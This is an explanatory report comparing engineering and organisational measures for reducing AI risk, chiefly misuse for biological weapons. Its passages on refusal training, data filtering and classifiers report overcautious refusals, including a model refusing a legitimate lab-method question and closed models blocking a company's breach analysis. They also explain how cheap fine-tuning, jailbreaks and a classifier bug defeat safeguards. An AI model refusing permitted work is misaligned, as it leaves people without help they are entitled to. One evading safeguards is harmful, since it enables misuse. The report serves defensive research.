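# Reducing AI risk by engineering and by organisation: robust and transparent models compared with governance, staff training and oversight

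## What separates engineering measures from organisational ones?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn patterns from large amounts of data and use them to write text, produce software or carry out tasks. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can answer expert questions in biology and work for long stretches with little supervision. These abilities can cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Developers reduce this danger through engineering measures, which change the system, and organisational measures, which change how people make decisions about it, check it and respond to problems.

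The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how several companies added safeguards in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A laboratory with this concern could install a filter, a separate program that reads each request and answer and blocks those that relate to weapons. It could also require named members of staff to approve the release. The chip maker Nvidia's published risk policy requires the head of a business unit to approve models at the fourth of five risk levels, and an independent committee to approve those at the fifth.

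The filter is an engineering measure, a change to the model or the technical system around it that works without anyone having to follow a rule each time. The approval rule is an organisational measure, which works through what people do. Organisational measures include rules, roles, decision procedures, staff training and outside checks. Once the filter is running, it processes every request in the same way. Approval depends on someone reading the test results, understanding them and being willing to refuse a release that colleagues want, but that person can also notice a danger that nobody designed the filter to detect.

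### Risk, robustness and transparency

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, rather than from ISO 31000, a general management standard that treats risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Under the management definition, a company can "treat" a risk by passing it to somebody else or accepting it, whereas the safety definition requires the harm itself to become less likely or less severe. The weapons filter makes harm less likely. A plan for withdrawing a model quickly after an incident does not prevent the first misuse but can limit the damage.

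Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended under unusual or hostile inputs. For example, language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, even when nobody is attacking them. Hostile inputs include jailbreaks, which get a model to produce output that its safeguards should block.

"Transparency" can describe a model or the company that develops it. Model transparency is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why, from its internal activity, reasoning and actions. Company transparency, or disclosure, is what a company tells outsiders about its models and practices. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues use "algorithmic transparency" and "interpretability" for the model and "institutional transparency" for the company. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by publishing a long system card (a developer's account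 of how it built and tested a model) for a model whose inner workings none of its engineers can explain.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity are engineering measures, while disclosure is an organisational one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that documentation does not reduce risk directly, although regulators, auditors and customers may act on what they learn from it. In their view, how to design documentation so that it reduces risk is still an open problem.

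### The hierarchy of controls

Much of the argument about engineering and organisation in AI borrows from occupational safety's long-standing way of ranking protective measures. The version published by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels, with the preferred one at the top. The right-hand column below adds the nearest counterparts in AI, which are loose because NIOSH writes only about workplaces.

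| Level | Workplace example | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Keep weapons-relevant texts out of the training data, so that the model never learns them |
| Substitution | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Use a less capable model where it is good enough |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | Filters on requests and answers; confining a model to a closed computing environment |
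| Administrative controls | Work process training, job rotation, limits on who may enter a hazardous area | Release approval, staff training, audits |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Hardening likely targets, for instance by repairing vulnerable software faster |

An "engineering measure", as defined above, is broader than NIOSH's engineering control because it also includes elimination and substitution when a developer achieves them by changing the system.

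NIOSH ranks the top three levels higher because they work "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. For example, ventilation protects workers even when they are tired, but a rule about rest breaks works only if the supervisor remembers to apply it. Engineering controls can cost more at first, but NIOSH expects them to cost less to run over time, especially where they protect many workers. It still considers administrative controls useful, particularly while an employer is putting something better in place.

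ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a shorter ranking for products, based on similar reasoning. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Ziosi and colleagues explain that protection built into the product is likely to stay effective, while a guard can fail or be bypassed, and the user may not follow the instructions. They order AI safeguards in roughly the same way, starting with the training data, then the model, the system around it and finally the wider world.

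The analogy is imperfect in several ways, starting with tampering. NIOSH says that the most effective engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. Many AI safeguards don't prevent this. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user may be able to remove its safeguards entirely. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge suppress it in most situations, but hostile users can easily bring it back.

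The hazard may also be a person, such as someone who wants a weapon and, unlike solvent vapour, will search for gaps in the filter meant to stop them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public contest whose entrants produced over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Workshop rules mostly protect the workers who must follow them, which gives those workers some reason to comply. An acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model, is addressed partly to people who intend to break it. NIOSH's scheme would put both this policy and a release-approval rule at the administrative level, yet there is far more reason to expect compliance with the release rule, because it binds employees, who can lose their jobs.

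Developers also update a model and connect it to new tools, and users change what they ask of it, so a monitor that worked at release can degrade. Even measures at the top of the hierarchy have uneven results. Emerging evidence suggests that removing training data can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but the same approach does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on using the classic ranking to choose AI measures in advance by their expected effectiveness. Determining whether the ranking still holds for AI requires evidence on particular measures.

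Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more basic objection. He draws on system safety, a field that has dealt with accidents in automated systems for decades. Its core assumption is that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe by themselves, so the analysis has to include the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around the system. This is hard to dispute as a claim about whole systems, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to spend the next month on a better filter or a better review procedure.

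Workplace safety offers a more everyday example of Dobbe's point. *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), a guide to protecting workers, classes a local exhaust system as an engineering control but notes that it requires training, periodic inspections and preventive maintenance, which are all administrative. A weapons filter likewise needs someone to update it, decide how strict it should be and look into the cases it gets wrong.

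### Two meanings of "training"

The word "training" causes confusion because it is used for both engineering and organisational measures. Training a model is an engineering measure because it changes the system by adjusting its parameters, the numbers learned from data that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Adversarial training, for example, adjusts them so that the model resists attempts at misuse. Staff training is an organisational measure that teaches people what to look for and what to do, and NIOSH lists it among administrative controls.

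The word "training" can describe either kind of measure. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 measures that fitted none of its categories. One, whose description includes the word "training", is a programme to improve employees' understanding of AI. Another, which has the word in its name, is a proposal to design models so that later modification becomes too costly for malicious users. Under the definitions used here, the first is an organisational measure and the second is an engineering one.

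### What the MIT taxonomy counts

That list is what remains from a much larger exercise. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, went through 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including a US government risk profile, a draft European code of practice and a Californian bill, and extracted every action that would reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk from AI. They tried using language models for this, but the models sometimes omitted measures or made them up, so the researchers did the work by hand. They extracted 831 mitigations, which they sorted as follows.

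| Category | Number | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Operational Process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing 127; data governance 57; monitoring after release 50 |
| Governance & Oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management 125; board structure and oversight 35; safety decision frameworks 31 |
| Transparency & Accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure 44; system documentation 37; incident reporting 30 |
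| Technical & Security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering 38; model and infrastructure security 32; content safety controls 22 |
| Unclassified | 16 (2%) | |

These categories do not match the distinction between engineering and organisational measures, so they do not show that engineering makes up an eighth of AI safety. Operational Process includes automated misuse detection, which is engineering, and Technical & Security includes background checks, which are organisational. Saeri and colleagues tried sorting measures by whether they targeted the model or human behaviour, but their final scheme mixes that split with the stages of a system's life.

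The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of documents. Two of the 13, the US risk profile with 203 mitigations and a British government paper with 170, supply 45 per cent of the total. An earlier version of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), says all 13 propose organisational mitigations, so a lean towards procedure is expected. A procedure also divides easily into many recommendations, while a training method that affects every answer a model gives may count only once.

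The count shows what governments, standards bodies and researchers have proposed. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions, and they caution that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or adoption. For example, model alignment, which means trying to make a system follow human values and intentions, accounts for only 9 of the 831 measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative singled it out as rarely mentioned despite its "fundamental importance" for catastrophic risks.

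### Two mixed cases

Many safeguards combine engineering and organisational measures. For example, a monitor might track a model's activity and page a human when something looks dangerous. The detection is engineering and runs without anyone's attention. The response is organisational, because someone must be on call, understand the alert and have the authority to stop the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring as detection and escalation more than direct risk reduction, and say its value depends on a timely response.

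Separating the two kinds of measure helps identify which one to improve. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the monitor flags 95 of every 100 dangerous episodes and the person on call acts in time on 60 per cent of the alerts. Together they stop 57 episodes in 100 (0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57). A perfect monitor would raise that only to 60, so any large improvement has to come from staffing. Bengio and colleagues list the "human in the loop" among technical safeguards, but the weaknesses they name are slow human decisions and automation bias, people's habit of relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Those are limits of people, so the human half of the arrangement belongs with the organisational measures. If the monitor halts the model by itself, the whole arrangement becomes engineering, but it also interrupts some harmless work.

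A rule about engineering can still be an organisational measure. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer or action, and developers can monitor it for signs of harmful intent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce benign-looking reasoning can learn misleading behaviour instead, which would make the monitor less useful. A company might therefore forbid its engineers to train models this way. That rule is an organisational measure because it works only as long as the engineers know it and follow it under deadline pressure. The company could pursue the same aim with an engineering measure, by building its training software so that the reasoning text never reaches the part that scores the model's output. This safeguard would last at least until someone rewrote the software.

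### Defence in depth

A laboratory worried about weapons can use both the filter and the approval rule. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together prevent many infections although none prevents them all. Their "Swiss cheese" diagram shows the safeguards as slices with holes, some of which are covered by the next slice. The layers are technical, organisational and societal. In the weapons example, the societal layer includes controls on the materials an attacker would still need after getting an answer from the model.

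Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, arrange their research agenda in the same way. Its first three areas are risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment. They added societal resilience as a fourth in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without incentives and accountability to make developers use them. Even a technical safeguard such as a filter therefore depends on an organisational decision to switch it on.

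Several safeguards together give more protection if they fail independently. If a filter's designers and an approving committee both rely on the same flawed test of what the model can do, that flaw can defeat both safeguards.

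## How is a model itself made more robust?

Much of the theory of robust models comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "lorry". In the 2010s researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They responded with adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which also show how much a developer can promise about a model and on what conditions. Neither method suits language models well in its original form. Developers of language models mostly keep dangerous material out of the training data, alter the model's internal activity or train it to refuse harmful requests.

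### Adversarial training

In ordinary training, a program shows the model an example, calculates a "loss" (a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong) and adjusts the parameters to lower it. Adversarial training first looks for the change to the example that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

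minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The model's parameters are θ, the loss is L, and δ is a change to the input. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, for example all those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. E stands for the average over the examples the model could meet. Training then goes as follows:

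1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, search S for the change that raises the loss most. The search starts at a random point, moves the input a little in the direction that increases the loss, brings it back if it has left S, and repeats.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples.
4. Take a new batch and search again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones for the new parameters.

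The search may not find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were similar, which suggests that other attacks of the same general type would not do much better. Their best model still classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. The figure for small colour photographs was only 46 per cent, rising to 64 per cent when the attacker had no direct access to the model.

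Training protects best against the changes it uses because the formula includes the loss only for changes inside S, so the same classifier may fail on a rotated picture or a slightly larger change. A developer can define S exactly for pictures, but nobody can list every way to phrase a dangerous request. A developer who trains a language model on known jailbreaks therefore has to hope that new ones will be similar.

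The method also has drawbacks. Mądry and colleagues needed much larger networks to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered pictures. *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) reports that this kind of training lowered accuracy on the ordinary task even when the changes were small, and that the extra computation slowed training.

### Randomised smoothing

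A classifier that has withstood every known attack may still fail against a new one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that many proposed defences had already failed this way. They proved a guarantee that covers every attack up to a stated size.

The method starts with an ordinary classifier, f, and makes many copies of the input with random noise added. It runs f on each copy and returns the class that f chooses most often. The result is a new, "smoothed" classifier, whose answer cannot change as long as the attacker alters the input by less than a radius R:

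R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. On a noisy copy, f returns the most common class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. R is a distance, calculated by squaring the change to each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root.

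If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues explain that a change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes across a picture but not a large sticker over part of it.

The method works because the noisy copies of the original picture and the altered picture overlap. If the change is small compared with the noise, most noisy copies of one could also have come from the other, so f's votes on the two groups cannot differ much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case for any classifier with the same pA. In the example above, a change of size 0.5 would at worst reduce the top class's share of the votes from 99 per cent to about 91 per cent. The share cannot fall to half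 until the change reaches 1.16.

Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies. This leaves a small chance of a false certificate. More sampling reduces that chance, but every extra copy requires another run of the network. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier got 67 per cent of pictures right when nobody attacked it, and they could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent. For a radius of 3.0 they needed more noise, and these figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify other kinds of change, along with several negative results for smoothing.

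This guarantee does not apply to open-ended language. The proof assumes continuous numbers as input and a fixed list of classes as possible answers. Adding a little noise to the word "virus" does not produce a slightly different word. A developer could add noise to the numbers that represent the word inside the model, but distance between those numbers is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. The attacker can translate a request or spread it over a long conversation, which changes nearly every word but keeps the purpose. Adding a single "not", however, may reverse the meaning, so the model's answer should change.

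The output is also hard to certify, because a long written answer does not fall into one of a fixed set of classes, and whether it is harmful can depend on what the reader already knows. A developer might still certify something narrower, such as a yes-or-no harm label that stays the same when any three words are changed, but that guarantee would not cover a paraphrase.

### Refusal training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In refusal training, these examples teach it to decline dangerous requests. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. If people prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon, the model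 learns to refuse such requests.

Developers still use this method, which dates from before 2025, but it has proved easy to undo. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described what fine-tuning adds as a minimal "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps (single adjustments of the parameters) of hostile fine-tuning can bring back the suppressed capability with negligible computation.

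This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because users can do the fine-tuning themselves. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several such models. They were comparable in capability to frontier models, and removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards an attack.

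When a company keeps the parameters private, refusal training doesn't have to survive this kind of tampering, but its effect can still vary from one version of the model to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of an OpenAI model released in November 2026. With the outside classifiers (filters around the model) switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on one biosecurity test, although previous OpenAI models had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. The assessment took less than three weeks in total. A developer can evidently restore refusals quickly, but may not notice they are gone unless somebody tests the model without its filters.

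### Training on internal representations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text at that point. Training on internal representations changes these activations as well as the final answer. This is meant to leave the model unable to process a dangerous topic properly, so that a jailbreak will fail even if it gets past the model's tendency to refuse.

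Circuit breaking, a method from 2024, adds small groups of new parameters at several layers of a model and trains them on one set of harmless texts and one set of harmful texts. The training aims to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless texts and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on harmful ones. This turn is meant to scramble the information that later layers need.

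Latent adversarial training applies the earlier min-max idea inside the model. It searches for changes δ to the activations, rather than to the input, that make the model produce unwanted output. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model behaves properly despite those changes. The developer no longer has to guess the wording of a jailbreak, but the protection still depends on which changes the search covers.

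O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking with and without latent adversarial training and found that the two versions performed about equally well overall. Both suppressed hazardous knowledge at first, but further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made them ineffective, even though the articles were not selected for biology and the training had no hostile purpose. A hospital that trained such a model on its own paperwork might remove the safeguard without knowing.

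### Removing dangerous material from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach, known as pretraining data filtering, by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The simplest version of the filter removed all the rest. Another version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

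The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, a proxy for weapons-related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with an expected 25 per cent for random guessing. To fix this, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

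The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. However, when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use it.

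| Test by O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary text | Held | Quickly became ineffective |
| Hostile fine-tuning on biology text | Held much longer | Gave way much sooner |
| Answer supplied in a passage | Failed | Held |
| Hostile fine-tuning and a supplied passage | Failed | Failed |

Together, the two methods protected the model against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but they still failed the test in the last row. A supplied passage may matter less than it seems, because a person who has already found the right paper can read it without the model. The weakness is more serious if the model can find and combine many papers that the person could not.

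O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, expecting this to make relearning harder. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a more modest effect in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent relative to a random-guessing baseline, while the model kept its useful capabilities. The filtered model is less helpful to an attacker but still has some hazardous knowledge.

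A newer approach, modular pretraining, keeps the dangerous material in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters. The developer can delete those parameters before releasing the model, or keep a complete version for trusted users. AE Studio (2026), a company that developed one such method with Anthropic, says that a single model trained this way matched several separately trained ones at every size tested, and that the protection held when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. These claims come from a press release, and the work on filtering shows that such a claim needs to specify how much retraining the protection withstood.

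### How durable is filtering in open-weight models?

A safeguard that withstands ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as a weak one can still be cheap to attack. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars in rented computing. That figure assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to train a model, and some attackers have neither. O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering greatly improves on earlier methods, but it would be a mistake to treat 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as out of reach.

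Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They did this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with university and biosecurity researchers. Biologists use these models to predict what a mutation will do, for example, but someone could also misuse them to help design a pathogen. Developers usually release them as open-weight models. Some have filtered out viral data first, and AISI notes that developers have used such filtering to justify open release.

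The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. They defined six nested groups of viral proteins and used the four broadest as filters. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8 per cent of database entries, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 per cent. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effects, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch.

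Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size. As the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 60 per cent. For non-viral mutations, they improved 99 per cent as much.

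The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which the average does not show. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest filtered model's loss of performance at filling in viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. Predictions for some other families hardly changed. A developer who reported only the average could therefore mislead readers about how well the filter covered a particular pathogen.

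Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The restored model lost a little of its ability on non-viral proteins, but much less than it regained on viral ones. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had not excluded, recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations.

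AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Filtering may be more durable in larger models, because recovering the filtered capabilities took a larger share of training data as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is a long extrapolation from 3 billion parameters, and evidence on language models is mixed. Earlier work on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters also found that filtering had more effect on larger models, but the share of training data needed for recovery did not grow with size.

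The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used only one design. They measured ability on viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. They also did not account for what it would take to find the withheld data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the data is public.

When the researchers withheld only some viral families, the models' performance fell mostly on those families, so the models needed data on a given family to become good at it. An attacker who cannot get that data will find the filter harder to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. These controls are largely organisational, and they would make the engineering measure last longer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly judges that filtering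 data that is already public slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

Few specialised models have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports safeguards in 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of other biological AI models.

### Lost capability and needless refusals

Filtering seems to do little harm to a model's performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss there, and some of the filtered protein models got slightly better at one non-viral task. The harm is mainly to people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons. A vaccine researcher loses the same help with viral mutations as an attacker does, and is less likely to go to the trouble of retraining the model. A company can reduce this harm by giving trusted users a database of the withheld material, because a filtered model can still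 use information it is given. This only works if the company controls access to the model, and it gives up that control if it publishes the parameters.

Refusals can also keep people with legitimate questions from getting answers the model could give. In September 2026 a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human cells from clinical samples before genetic analysis. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist gave the best of those answers 85 per cent. This is one question on a personal blog, and the refusal may have come from a classifier outside the model, so it cannot show how often refusal training causes such errors.

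Needless refusals can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face needed help analysing the attack. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked this work as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Stricter refusals may therefore lead some legitimate users to choose models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

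## What do filters around a model add?

Refusal training and data filtering change the model itself, while a filter around the model can block a dangerous answer that the model would otherwise give. Most such filters are classifiers, separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. A company can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, but the filter protects only models whose parameters stay private.

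Anthropic has described two generations of its filters, a year apart, with figures for their effectiveness and drawbacks. Both aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which work for most requests in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The 2025 design

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on each side of the model. The input classifier checked the user's request, and the output classifier checked the answer. The name refers to a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. Explaining school chemistry is on the permitted list, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden one. The researchers turned the rules into a filter as follows:

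1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known kinds of jailbreak.
3. The researchers fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, with a stock of ordinary text mixed in to reduce false alarms.

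To cover a new danger, they rewrite the rules and repeat the process.

Users see the text as the model produces it, so the output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The cutoff depends on ordinary software working properly. One tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

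The published results come from two versions of the system. The researchers invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means testing it by trying to make it fail, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

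A later version was practical to use. It refused a further 0.38 per cent of real traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks, and it refused over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on an earlier version, so they do not show how strong this one was. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that one universal jailbreak had been found through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults.

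### Judging the answer together with the question

A classifier that reads only one side of a conversation can miss harm that is obvious from both sides. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited this weakness. They replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes.

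Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks on the old design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the old pair, largely because a bigger model now had to read every answer.

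### Filtering in two stages

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing required by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on exchanges that the first one flagged. The lightweight classifier never refuses anything by itself, so its false alarms use some extra computing but do not annoy users. It can therefore be fairly weak and have a low threshold for flagging.

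In the intermediate version of the system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the costly one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the costly classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the average is:

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

Running the two classifiers in sequence costs 43 per cent as much as running the costly one on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that total (0.333/0.433). Even if it passed nothing on, the total would fall only to 33 per cent, so any large further saving had to come from a cheaper way to screen the traffic.

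The whole intermediate system needed 5.4 times less computing than the original exchange classifier. The two stages account for only part of that reduction, because a newer version of the more compute-intensive classifier had already cut computing threefold.

The final system screens traffic with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The main model already computes that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

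The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to an outside classifier. Ignoring the probe's own computing, the average is 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the outside classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the added computing for the whole system at roughly 1 per cent.

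### How many requests does it refuse?

A million exchanges would bring 3,800 extra refusals at the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, and 500 at the final system's rate of 0.05 per cent. This is the 87 per cent drop that Anthropic reports.

The comparison overstates the benefit of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the old pair of classifiers and this time measured a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. The final system refuses about a third fewer requests than that. Most of the reported drop must therefore come from something other than the new arrangement of classifiers, such as different training or thresholds. The final system also refuses slightly more requests than the two versions just before it.

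Some of those 500 refusals were presumably correct, since the figure covers all real traffic, including dangerous requests. The mistakes probably affect some users more than others. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the outside classifiers did, so a chemist's requests may be flagged much more often than the average suggests.

### What the bounty hunters found

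Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers up to $35,000 to attack each version. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Version | Computing (old pair = 100) | Refusals per million | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
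|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair, rebuilt | 100 | 730 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 360 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
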